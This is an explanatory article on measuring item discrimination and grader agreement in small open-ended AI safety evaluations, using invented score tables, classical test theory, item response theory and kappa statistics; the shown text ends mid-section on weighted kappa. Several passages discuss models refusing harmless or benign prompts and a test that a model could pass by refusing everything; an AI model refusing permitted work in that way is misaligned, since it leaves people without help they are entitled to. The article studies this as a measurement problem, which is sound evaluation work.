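# Item discrimination and rubric reliability in small open-ended AI safety evaluations

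## What a small open-ended safety evaluation consists of

Developers, governments and researchers use AI safety evaluations to test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or whether it will when asked. Many of these evaluations consist of written prompts. In an open-ended evaluation, the model answers in its own words, and a human or another model scores the answer against a rubric, a set of written criteria for each possible score. Small open-ended evaluations have a few dozen prompts, and their makers often run them on fewer than ten models.

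Educators have long had ways to check free-response tests. They look at whether strong students do better than weak ones on each question, a property called item discrimination. They also compare the marks that different graders give the same answer, and collect evidence on whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. An item is one prompt together with its rubric, and a test taker is the student or model that answers it. Educators developed these checks on large groups of students. An evaluation with thirty prompts and eight models provides far less data for them, and how much less depends on which parts the evaluator repeats.

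### From a prompt to a published claim

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses open-ended questions as its broadest and quickest tests. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how AISI staff write and grade them. Answers are usually 100 to 400 words long. AISI uses open questions more than multiple choice because people normally ask chatbots open questions, and because a model can find the right multiple-choice option by ruling out the wrong ones.

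The writers start from a risk model, an account of who might do harm with an AI model's help and how. They consider what a correct answer would imply about that risk, who would plausibly ask the question, and whether a simple web search would turn up the answer. They often see draft questions that fail because they read like exam questions rather than something a real user would type. For each question they also write grading guidance, which sets out what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The guidance must match the question. If it requires two points out of a list of five, the question must ask for two. If the question asks only for the name of the prime minister, the guidance should give the name and leave out the date of the election, or an automated grader may mark down a good answer for omitting the date. People or AI systems then answer the draft questions, and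 the writers revise, typically over two or three rounds. If an answer is hard to grade, they take that as a sign that the guidance needs work.

During the evaluation, each model typically answers every question five times, and AISI averages the grades. Another language model receives the question, the guidance and the answer, and gives one of four grades: C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect, or N for no answer, which includes refusals. When AISI tests a new system, human experts typically grade 50 of its answers on each evaluation, and AISI compares their grades with the automated ones. On finished question sets, the agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, is usually between 0.75 and 0.90.

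The averages eventually reach the public. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used two such sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with over 280 questions. Experts with a PhD or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and the best models exceeded the experts by up to 60%. The 60% must be relative, because the same chart puts the 2022 biology models 40% below the experts, and a score 40 percentage points below 38% would be negative. The best biology score was therefore about 61%. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reported the result under a headline that models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". The text below the headline is more qualified, describing chemistry as still catching up and adding that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support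 a PhD researcher gives.

A bad question affects a model's average more when the test is short. One worthless item can shift the average by more than three percentage points in a 30-question test, but by at most about a third of a point in a 280-question test.

### An invented example and its response matrix

In this invented example, an evaluation has 30 prompts in which a user asks for help with something that could hurt someone. It tests whether a model withholds the dangerous part and still helps with the rest. The rubric for each prompt runs from 0 (the model gives the dangerous help in full) to 4 (it withholds that help and handles any legitimate part of the request well). Eight models answer each prompt once, for a total of 240 answers. Two graders each score every answer, producing 480 scores.

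A response matrix holds the results, with one row per test taker and one column per item. Each cell below is the mean of the two graders' scores.

| Model (invented) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | … | Mean of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 | … | 3.4 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | … | 3.2 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | … | 3.1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | … | 2.9 |
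| E | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | … | 2.6 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | … | 2.4 |
| G | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | … | 2.1 |
| H | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | … | 1.8 |
| Item mean | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | … | 2.7 |

Most published results use only the right-hand column, but the checks that educators apply to single questions use the columns to its left. Every model gets full marks on item 1. Items 2 and 3 put the models in roughly the same order as the whole test, item 4 reverses that order, and item 5 shows hardly any order.

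### True scores, reliability and validity

Classical test theory, which Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904, treats each observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the score that the test taker got. T, the true score, is the average that the same test taker would get over endlessly many independent repetitions of the test. E, the error, is the difference between the two on this occasion. Because T is an average over repetitions, the errors around it average to zero and have no correlation with T across test takers. The variances therefore add, var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences:

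reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

In the invented example, the eight means have a variance of about 0.32. If a model's mean would vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 across repeats of the whole evaluation with new prompts of the same kind, new answers and new graders, the error variance is about 0.06 and the reliability about 0.80. Dropping the four weakest models reduces the variance of the means to 0.04, which is less than the error variance and leaves none to attribute to true differences. Because reliability depends on the test takers as well as the test, the same prompts, rubrics and graders can rank all eight models tolerably well but cannot rank the best four.

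Brennan's *Measurement Models* (2021) calls the equation "deceptively simple". One difficulty is that it doesn't specify which variation counts as error, E. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards issued by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and a third body, gives the usual answer. If the tasks on a test are a sample from a larger domain of similar tasks, random variation between samples is error, and so is variation among qualified graders. An evaluator who reruns the same 30 prompts with the same graders and gets the same averages has learned about only one kind of error, the variation between runs.

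Validity is separate from reliability. APA's chapter *Validity* defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Testers therefore have to defend the interpretation, and a test with two uses needs two defences. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI models, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. AISI's averages could likewise be the same on every repetition without showing whether a high-scoring model would be of much use to anyone in a laboratory.

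### When the test takers are models

An evaluator of leading models can test only the handful that companies offer, and these have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when those came from different companies.

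Models' errors are also correlated on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For 15 small models on numerical estimation problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Part of any such correlation comes from questions that are hard for everyone, so students' errors would be correlated too. The figures from Kim and colleagues are the better guide because they count only shared wrong answers. None of these studies used safety prompts, but eight models from three companies probably provide less information about an item than eight unrelated test takers would. A quirk in one company's training can push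 three or four models' scores on an item in the same direction, making the item appear to separate safe models from unsafe ones.

Evaluators can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, which test theorists could only imagine doing with people. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick explained the true score in their standard 1968 treatment of classical test theory. Someone asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, asks him again, and keeps count of the answers. The thought experiment needs the brainwashing because real people learn, tire and get used to the test, so their first answer affects their second. The statistician Truman Kelley, whom Traub quotes, also cited memory as the reason not to estimate reliability by giving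 the same test twice.

A model does not need its memory erased between repeated questions, because each session through a programming interface (API) starts with no memory of earlier ones, as *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) points out. In the study of estimation problems, the errors in one model's repeated answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated.

Repetition matters for safety prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at several temperatures (settings that control the randomness of the output). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on different runs. At temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary, 5% to 12% of the prompts still changed label. Some of those changes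 came from the grading model rather than the model under test. Larger models may be more consistent.

Because the invented example has only one answer per cell, a score of 1 for model D on item 5 could reflect either a lasting weakness on that prompt or one unlucky answer. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains that no statistic can separate the two without repeated runs.

### Four sample sizes

The size of an evaluation can be measured in at least four ways, and published totals tend to obscure the differences between them. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 30 prompts in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Thirteen clinicians had rated each prompt for the risk of answering it directly. Five models received every prompt 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which produced 30,000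 replies. A language model labelled each reply as a direct answer or not.

| Sample | Invented example | Cantor and colleagues | What a larger number reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 | 30 | luck in which prompts the writers chose |
| Models | 8 | 5, each by two routes | luck in which models happen to make an item look good or bad |
| Graders | 2 | 1 language model, with a check on 300 human-coded replies | the leniency or quirks of one grader |
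| Runs per model and prompt | 1 | 100 per route | chance variation in a model's answers |

The 30,000 replies give a precise estimate of how often each of these models answers each of these prompts. But the sample size for deciding whether a given prompt separates cautious models from incautious ones is five, the number of models, because the app and API versions of one model are about as closely related as two test takers can be. One could argue for counting the versions separately, which would give ten, because they behaved differently. On the prompts with the highest risk rating, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% of app replies.

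For judging how well the prompts represent what people in distress ask, the sample size is the number of prompts, which has stayed at 30 across three studies. An earlier study put the same prompts to three chatbots and collected 9,000 replies. *Beyond Simulations* used them again on four models and collected 12,000. The three studies have 51,000 replies in total.

### How an item can be weak

Some prompts are ambiguous. A user who asks how to "get rid of" a neighbour's dog may want to find it a kennel or to poison it, and two models that interpret the request differently will get different scores for reasons that have little to do with safety. AISI gives a milder example, in which the grading guidance requires two points but the question gives no indication of this.

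Other faults are in the rubric. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a smaller AISI test in which models write instructions for long scientific procedures and a grading model scores them from 0 to 10. One task was to modify a petunia genetically. When human experts checked a small subset of the solutions that the grading model had passed as feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was the requirement that a solution name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. The experts applied this requirement strictly, while the grading model accepted generic descriptions. The rubric's writers then had to decide whether naming the vector matters for success. A rubric can also be wrong, for instance by omitting a method that works, so that good answers earn low scores.

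Inconsistent grading can make an item less useful even when its rubric is sound. Larsen had two language models label the same answers from one of the tested models, using the same three-category rubric. The share of prompts that changed category across runs was 32% under one grader's labels and 27% under the other's.

An item may also measure something other than the test's construct, the property the test is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* cites benign prompts that a safety test had labelled harmful, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request loses marks even though it has done nothing unsafe. The opposite error rewards models that refuse anything sensitive. This may have happened to item 4 of the invented example, if its rubric gives full marks for any refusal and the models that score lowest on the whole test refuse most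 often. But a misleading prompt or a reversed rubric scale would produce the same column of scores, so an evaluator has to read the prompt, the rubric and the answers to find the cause.

Finally, an item may have no spread, like item 1, where every model scores 4. Such an item cannot help rank models, though it may still confirm that all of them meet a standard. Spread also depends on which models are tested. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that in the first study with the 30 suicide-related prompts, all three chatbots declined the prompts with the highest risk rating. When Cantor and colleagues put the same prompts to newer models through the API, about a quarter of the replies were direct.

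## Item discrimination in classical test theory

Testers measure item discrimination in two main ways, both in use by the 1930s. They compare how the highest and lowest scorers on the test did on the item, or they correlate item scores with total test scores. Both methods measure how well an item agrees with the test it belongs to.

### Comparing the top and bottom groups

The upper-lower index, usually written D, needs only arithmetic. The tester ranks everyone by total score and takes groups of equal size from the top and the bottom. D is the proportion of the upper group who got the item right minus the proportion of the lower group who did:

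D = p_U − p_L

If 80% of the upper group (p_U) and 30% of the lower group (p_L) get an item right, D is p_U − p_L = 0.5. D ranges from −1 to +1. *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics* defends this difference as an exact measure of how effectively an item discriminates. Pairing every member of the upper group with every member of the lower group shows why. The share of pairs in which only the upper-group member gets the item right is p_U(1 − p_L), and the share in which only the lower-group member does is p_L(1 − p_U). The first share minus the second is p_U − p_L.

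Each group usually contains 27% of the test takers, a figure that Truman Kelley justified in 1939. Smaller groups lie further apart in ability, but their averages are noisier. If total scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the groups is largest relative to its error at 27%. In *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, Metsämuuronen (2025) notes that Kelley restricted this result to normally distributed scores on a test of medium difficulty, and recommends 20% instead. In *Comparison of Several Popular Discrimination Indices Based on Different Criteria*, Liu (2008) compared group sizes on an English exam taken by 1,059 students at a Chinese high school and recommended that teachers use 33%. The choice hardly matters for eight models, because 20% and 27% both round to two models and 33% rounds to three.

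For scores from 0 to 4, points replace correct answers:

D = (upper group's points on the item − lower group's points) / (group size × 4)

This version tends to understate how well an item discriminates. Metsämuuronen gives an example with 15 test takers whose scores on one item rise from 0 to 4 without contradicting their order on the test. With four people in each group, the upper group earns all 16 available points and the lower group earns 4, so D is only 0.75. D reaches 1 only when everyone in the upper group gets full marks and everyone in the lower group gets none. If the weakest models in a safety evaluation all score 3 on a prompt scored out of 4 and the strongest all score 4, D is 0.25, even if the prompt orders the models perfectly.

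### Correlating an item with the total

A correlation uses every test taker, including those in the middle. When an item is simply right or wrong, testers call its correlation with the test score the point-biserial correlation. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation with the item scored 0 or 1, which simplifies to:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the mean test scores of those who got the item right and those who got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of the test scores, and p is the proportion who got the item right. For items scored from 0 to 4, testers use the general Pearson formula, which divides the covariance of the item and test scores by the product of their standard deviations.

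An item's correlation with the test score depends on whether the score includes that item. If it does, the correlation is called an item-total correlation, and it is too high because the item is partly correlated with itself. With 30 unrelated items of equal variance, each item still correlates with the total at 1/√30, or about 0.18. The correlation rises to about 0.32 with ten such items and 0.45 with five. An evaluator who sorts 30 prompts into six categories of harm, with five in each, and correlates each prompt with its category's total could therefore get respectable correlations even if the prompts were unrelated.

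The item-rest correlation removes the problem by leaving the item out of the total. As *Corrected item-total correlations (CITCs)* explains, it is zero for an item unrelated to the others. Lertap's *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for an item-analysis program, warns that the inflation can be noticeable on tests of about 30 items or fewer. It is smaller when the other items agree with one another, because the total then varies more. An evaluator who has only the item-total correlation, r_T, can still recover the item-rest correlation from the standard deviations of the item (s_i) and the total (s_T):

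r_rest = (r_T s_T − s_i) / √(s_T² + s_i² − 2 r_T s_T s_i)

Metsämuuronen cites Henrysson (1963), in *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis*, as the source for the item-rest correlation.

### Three candidates for one place

In this invented example, an evaluator has chosen 29 of the 30 prompts and is selecting the last one from three candidates. Eight models have answered those 29 prompts and all three candidates, and each row of the table represents one model.

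| Total on the other 29 items (invented) | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 66 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 74 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 78 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 82 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 88 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Item-rest correlation** | 0.97 | −0.84 | undefined |
| **D, two models per group** | 0.75 | −0.63 | 0 |

To get item A's correlation, the evaluator subtracts the mean score (2.5) from each model's score and the mean total (76.5) from each model's total, multiplies the two differences for each model, and adds up the products, which gives 92. The squared differences add up to 10 for the item and 902 for the totals, so r = 92/√(10 × 902) = 0.97. For item B, the same steps give −69/√(7.5 × 902) = −0.84. Item C's scores never differ from their mean, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

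Item A's figure is what an evaluator would hope to see, but a flaw in the test could also produce it. The prompt may be a near copy of others in the test and add almost no information, a problem that Linacre (2002), in *Item Discrimination Indices*, calls the attenuation paradox. Or all 30 rubrics may share a fault, such as giving full marks for any refusal. Richardson (1936), in *Notes on the Rationale of Item Analysis*, wrote that the coefficient "merely tells whether or not an item is in step with other items". Course notes from the University of Delaware similarly point out that teachers almost never have proof that the total score is valid, so they cannot conclude that an item is valid because it agrees with that score.

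Item B ranks the models in almost reverse order, as item 4 of the response matrix did, and the cause could again be a reversed scale, a faulty rubric or a misleading prompt. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench that asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores. Item B could also be a sound measure of a different trait.

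All eight models got the same score on item C, as on item 1 of the response matrix. Either all eight are safe on this prompt or the rubric is too generous. D is 0 for item C, but it would also be about 0 for an item whose scores varied randomly across models, so an evaluator should check the spread of scores before interpreting D. With only eight models, the figures for items A and B have a large sampling error.

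### Ebel's cut-offs

The best-known standards for discrimination come from the American testing specialist Robert Ebel. Linacre traces them to a 1954 article on analysing classroom tests, in which Ebel regarded D values of 0.40 and above as high and values below 0.20 as low. Metsämuuronen cites a 1965 work by Ebel for 0.20 as the level at which an item is in danger of rejection. These are rules of thumb for D when it is calculated from right-or-wrong items, using upper and lower groups of 27%.

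Ebel's cut-offs for D do not carry over well to correlations. *Validity evaluation of a mock examination including multimedia-assisted items* (2026) reports both D and item-total correlations for a trial nursing exam with 515 participants. On the multimedia items, D averaged 0.29 and the correlation averaged 0.21. The highest D was 0.63, while the highest correlation was 0.40, so an evaluator who applied Ebel's upper cut-off to the correlations would have rated almost no items as high. With rubric scores, the correlation can instead be higher than D. In the invented example, an item on which the four lower models score 3 and the four higher ones score 4 has a D of 0.25 and an item-rest correlation of 0.85.

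Difficulty also limits the correlation. The 0.85 above is the maximum for a pass/fail item that four of these eight models pass. If only the lowest-ranked model fails, the item still agrees perfectly with the ranking, but the correlation is 0.59. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore look weaker than prompts of medium difficulty even when they work equally well.

Low discrimination values are common in classroom tests, according to the Delaware notes, partly because one test usually covers several kinds of learning. Items from the smaller part of such a test cannot correlate highly with a total score that comes mostly from the larger part. The notes advise teachers to keep these items if they have no defect and are needed to cover the subject, because discarding them lowers validity. That advice suits safety evaluations, which often include a few prompts on each of many dangers.

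### Why a negative correlation is suspicious

A low correlation has many innocent causes, but if all the items measure one trait, a negative one should not occur except by chance. Truong and colleagues prove this for right-or-wrong items. Suppose that a single trait, θ, drives the scores and that the expected score on every item rises with it. Suppose also that among test takers with the same θ, scores on one item have no relation to scores on another. If m_j(θ) is the expected score on item j, the covariance between items j and k is:

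Cov(X_j, X_k) = E[Cov(X_j, X_k | θ)] + Cov(m_j(θ), m_k(θ))

The expectation on the right is zero, because test takers with equal θ show no relation between the items. That leaves the covariance of the two expected scores. Pick any two test takers, with traits θ and θ′. Whoever has more of the trait has the higher expected score on both items, so this product cannot be negative:

(m_j(θ) − m_j(θ′)) × (m_k(θ) − m_k(θ′))

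Its average over random pairs of test takers is twice the covariance of m_j and m_k, so that covariance cannot be negative either. It is positive if both expected scores actually rise over the range of the test takers. Item j's covariance with the rest of the test is the sum of its covariances with the other items, so it is then positive too.

Truong and colleagues leave graded scores to future work, but their argument uses only expected scores, so it also applies to a rubric from 0 to 4. Positive correlations between items don't prove that the items measure the intended trait, because something else can cause them. For instance, a grader who likes one model's style might give all its answers higher scores.

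The result also assumes that there is only one trait. Truong and colleagues show that with several traits, the covariance between items j and k has approximately the same sign as λ_jᵀ Σ λ_k, where λ_j lists how strongly item j depends on each trait and Σ is the covariance matrix of the traits across test takers. The sign can be negative if a higher score on one item reflects less of a trait while higher scores on other items reflect more of it, or if the traits are negatively correlated, even when every item is sound.

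Safety evaluations could easily measure opposed traits. In an invented example, 20 of the 30 prompts test whether a model withholds dangerous help, and 10 test whether it answers harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Each score is the relevant trait plus independent noise, and the trait and the noise each have a variance of 1. The traits correlate at −0.6 across models, because models that withhold dangerous help more often also refuse harmless questions more often. Each helpfulness item has a covariance of 1 with each of the other nine and −0.6 with each of the 20 withholding items, so its covariances sum to 9 − 12 = −3. Its item-rest correlation is −0.12, compared with 0.57 for a withholding item.

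An evaluator who deleted every item with a negative correlation would lose all ten helpfulness prompts and leave a test that a model could pass by refusing everything. Correlating each helpfulness item only with the other nine gives a correlation of 0.67, so the evaluator should decide which prompts belong together before calculating anything. The drawback is that each item is then compared with a total based on fewer items.

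### Cronbach's alpha and KR-20

Item discrimination also feeds into the most widely used estimate of a test's reliability, coefficient alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach named in 1951. For k items with variances σ_i² and a total with variance σ_X², it is:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_X²)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. Positive correlations between items increase the variance of the total and raise alpha. KR-20, which Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published in 1937, is the same formula for items scored right or wrong, where each item's variance is p(1 − p) and p is the proportion of correct answers.

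Liu expresses the standard deviation of the total score as the sum, over all items, of each item's standard deviation times its item-total correlation, Σσ_iρ_iX, which links alpha to item discrimination. If 30 items each have a standard deviation of 1 and an item-total correlation of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 15 and alpha is 0.90. If the correlations are 0.3, the standard deviation falls to 9 and alpha to 0.65.

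Suppose the variances of the other 29 items add up to 35, which makes their alpha 0.75. Adding candidate prompt A raises alpha to 0.79, adding B lowers it to 0.70, and adding C leaves it at 0.75. Many statistics programs print the alpha that would remain after deleting each item, which tempts users to keep deleting items until alpha is high enough. If they choose deletions and recompute alpha from the same eight models' scores, they will overstate the reliability of the remaining items, because some of the deleted items looked bad only by chance.

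Alpha equals reliability only if the items reflect the same true score, apart from constant differences in difficulty, and their errors are independent. If some items reflect the true score more strongly than others, alpha is too low. If the items share errors, alpha can be too high. For example, when the grader favours one model's style, the favouritism can raise alpha just as a real difference between models would.

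A high alpha does not show that a test measures one trait. For example, two six-item tests in which every item has a variance of 10 can both have an alpha of 0.72 even though their items are related differently. In one, every pair of items has a covariance of 3. In the other, the items form two sets of three, with covariances of 6 within a set and 1 between sets.

### How grading noise lowers the correlation

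An inconsistent grader makes a good prompt look weak. Random grading errors add to the variance of an item's scores but not to their covariance with the other items, so the correlation shrinks:

observed r = r × √ρ

Here r is the item-rest correlation that error-free grading would give, and ρ is the reliability of the item's scores, the share of their variance not due to grading error. Errors on the other 29 items matter less because they largely cancel out in the total.

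If a prompt's correlation would be 0.40 with perfect grading, but half the variance in one grader's scores is error, the observed correlation is 0.28. Averaging the scores of two independent graders halves the error variance, which raises the reliability ρ from 0.50 to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.33. Random variation in a model's answers, which Larsen measured by repeating harmful prompts, lowers the correlation in the same way, and averaging the scores of several answers per prompt reduces this effect.

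Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but does not reverse it. It could explain a correlation of 0.1 but would not explain item B well. For item B, an evaluator should consider both a systematic cause and chance variation from testing so few models.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory describes discrimination as a property of a curve. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a test taker with trait level θ passes an item is:

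P(pass | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the trait level at which the chance of passing is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. With a = 2, a test taker one unit above b passes 88% of the time and one who is one unit below passes 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The slope a describes how the item behaves near one trait level and, if the model is right, stays the same whoever takes the test, whereas a correlation summarises the item across a whole group and changes with the group's make-up.

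The two are closely related. *State of the psychometric methods*, a commentary on three analyses of a set of 51 questions about depression, converts an item's factor loading ρ, its estimated correlation with the underlying trait, into a slope:

a = 1.7ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

Loadings of 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to slopes of about 0.35 and 0.74. Across the 51 questions, slopes converted from loadings correlated at 0.98 with slopes estimated directly with an item response model. For "I felt hopeless", the converted slope was 4.20 and the direct estimate was 4.46.

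However, putting an ordinary item-total correlation into the formula in place of a loading gives too low a slope. Right-or-wrong scoring and errors in the total both lower the correlation, while the model accounts for them. The multimedia items in the nursing exam had a mean item-total correlation of 0.21, which would convert to a slope of 0.37, but their mean estimated slope was 0.67.

Most published safety scores are plain averages, so they depend only on the total score. Truong and colleagues show that the total score contains all the information that right-or-wrong answers give about a model's trait level only if every item has the same slope, as in the Rasch model. If the slopes differ, the best estimate of a model's trait level gives more weight to the steeper items.

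Estimating the slopes takes far more test takers than a small evaluation has. If eight models each answer 30 pass-or-fail prompts, there are only 240 answers from which to estimate 60 item parameters and eight trait levels. A common version for scores from 0 to 4 has a slope and four thresholds per item, or 150 parameters for the same 30 prompts. Even with 515 participants, some difficulty estimates for the nursing exam were extreme and had large standard errors.

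Linacre also describes a feedback loop in the estimation. Passing a steep item raises a test taker's estimated trait, which makes the item look steeper, so programs have to limit the slopes or assume a distribution for the traits. With eight models, the estimates would depend heavily on those assumptions.

Linacre also compared several indices on one set of right-or-wrong test data and concluded that the point-biserial correlation captured the useful information about discrimination. The indices gave conflicting results for one easy item, which had a low correlation but a high slope because a few test takers had unexpectedly got it wrong.

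## Agreement between graders and the sources of variance in rubric scores

A prompt can have a low item-rest correlation because the prompt is poor, its rubric is vague or the graders are careless, and the correlation alone cannot separate these causes. An evaluator can check the grading directly by having two people or models score the same answers. This check does not depend on how the evaluated models rank, so it is useful when there are only a few of them. Choosing a statistic to measure agreement is difficult. As ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, the same scores can be labeled anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, and a researcher who wants to defend a rubric could look for the one that makes agreement look best.

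### Chance agreement on pass/fail scores

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It can be high by chance. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example of two observers who agree 68% of the time although their ratings are unrelated. Two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random would also be expected to agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

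Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

### When harmful answers are rare

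In this invented example, two graders label each of 240 answers (8 models, 30 prompts) as harmful or as a pass.

| Invented labels | Grader 2: harmful | Grader 2: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: harmful | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Grader 1: pass | 6 | 222 | 228 |
| Total | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The graders agree on 228 of 240 answers, or 95%. Each marks 5% of the answers as harmful, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47.

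Feinstein and Cicchetti described results like this in 1990 and called it a paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high. It happens when nearly all the cases belong to one category. If the graders had still disagreed on 12 answers but had split the other 228 evenly between harmful and pass, kappa would have been 0.90. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the effect with ratings of 60 eyes. The examiners agreed on 88%, but kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the matching ratings so that about half were "yes" and half "no" raised kappa to 0.77.

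Several statisticians have proposed replacements. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares some of them on 14 invented tables. One, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.90 for the 240 answers. Another, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement in a way that yields a small value when one category dominates, and gives 0.94. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third, Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, which gives 0.95. They see it as an advantage of AC1 and B that both stay close to the observed agreement when most cases fall into one category.

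That closeness is a drawback for a safety evaluation. If grader 2 had passed all 240 answers without reading them, agreement with grader 1 would still be 95% and PABAK would still be 0.90. AC1 would be 0.95 and kappa would be zero. Similarly, in one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's own tables, the two observers never agree on a case of the rarer category, yet AC1 is 0.89, while kappa is −0.05.

The comparison with a balanced sample also favors the graders, because it assumes that they would disagree equally often on a different mix of answers. The invented graders disagreed on 12 of the 18 answers that at least one of them flagged, so a sample with more harmful answers would probably contain more disagreement. Kappa's low value therefore reflects a real weakness in these graders, although it describes that weakness poorly.

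Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each category. Agreement on harmful answers is twice the number that both graders flagged, divided by the total number of flags, which gives 2 × 6 / (12 + 12) = 0.50. The same calculation for passes gives 2 × 222 / (228 + 228) = 0.97. These figures are more useful than any single coefficient because they show that when one grader passes an answer, the other nearly always does too, but when one flags an answer as harmful, the other agrees only half the time.

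Even so, an evaluator should publish the whole table. Suppose grader 1 had flagged 18 answers and grader 2 had flagged only six of those 18. Overall agreement and the two category figures would stay the same, and kappa would be 0.48. But grader 1 would now be the stricter grader, whereas in the original table the graders flag different answers, and the evaluator would want to know what the 12 extra answers have in common. The slight rise in kappa is a mild case of Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when the graders use a category at different rates. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, both with 60% agreement, kappa is 0.13 when the observers say "yes" to 70% and 60% of cases, and 0.26 when they say "yes" to 30% and 60%.

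The table also shows that kappa can depend on just a few answers. Each grader marked 12 answers as harmful, and six answers were on both lists. If eight had been on both, kappa would have been 0.65. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing the two categories when researchers can choose their cases. An evaluator could do this by double-grading extra answers that look harmful, but kappa would then describe that selected sample and not the full set of answers.

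### Rubric scores from 0 to 4

Ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a disagreement just as serious as a 0 against a 4. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights, the formula is:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference between the graders' scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

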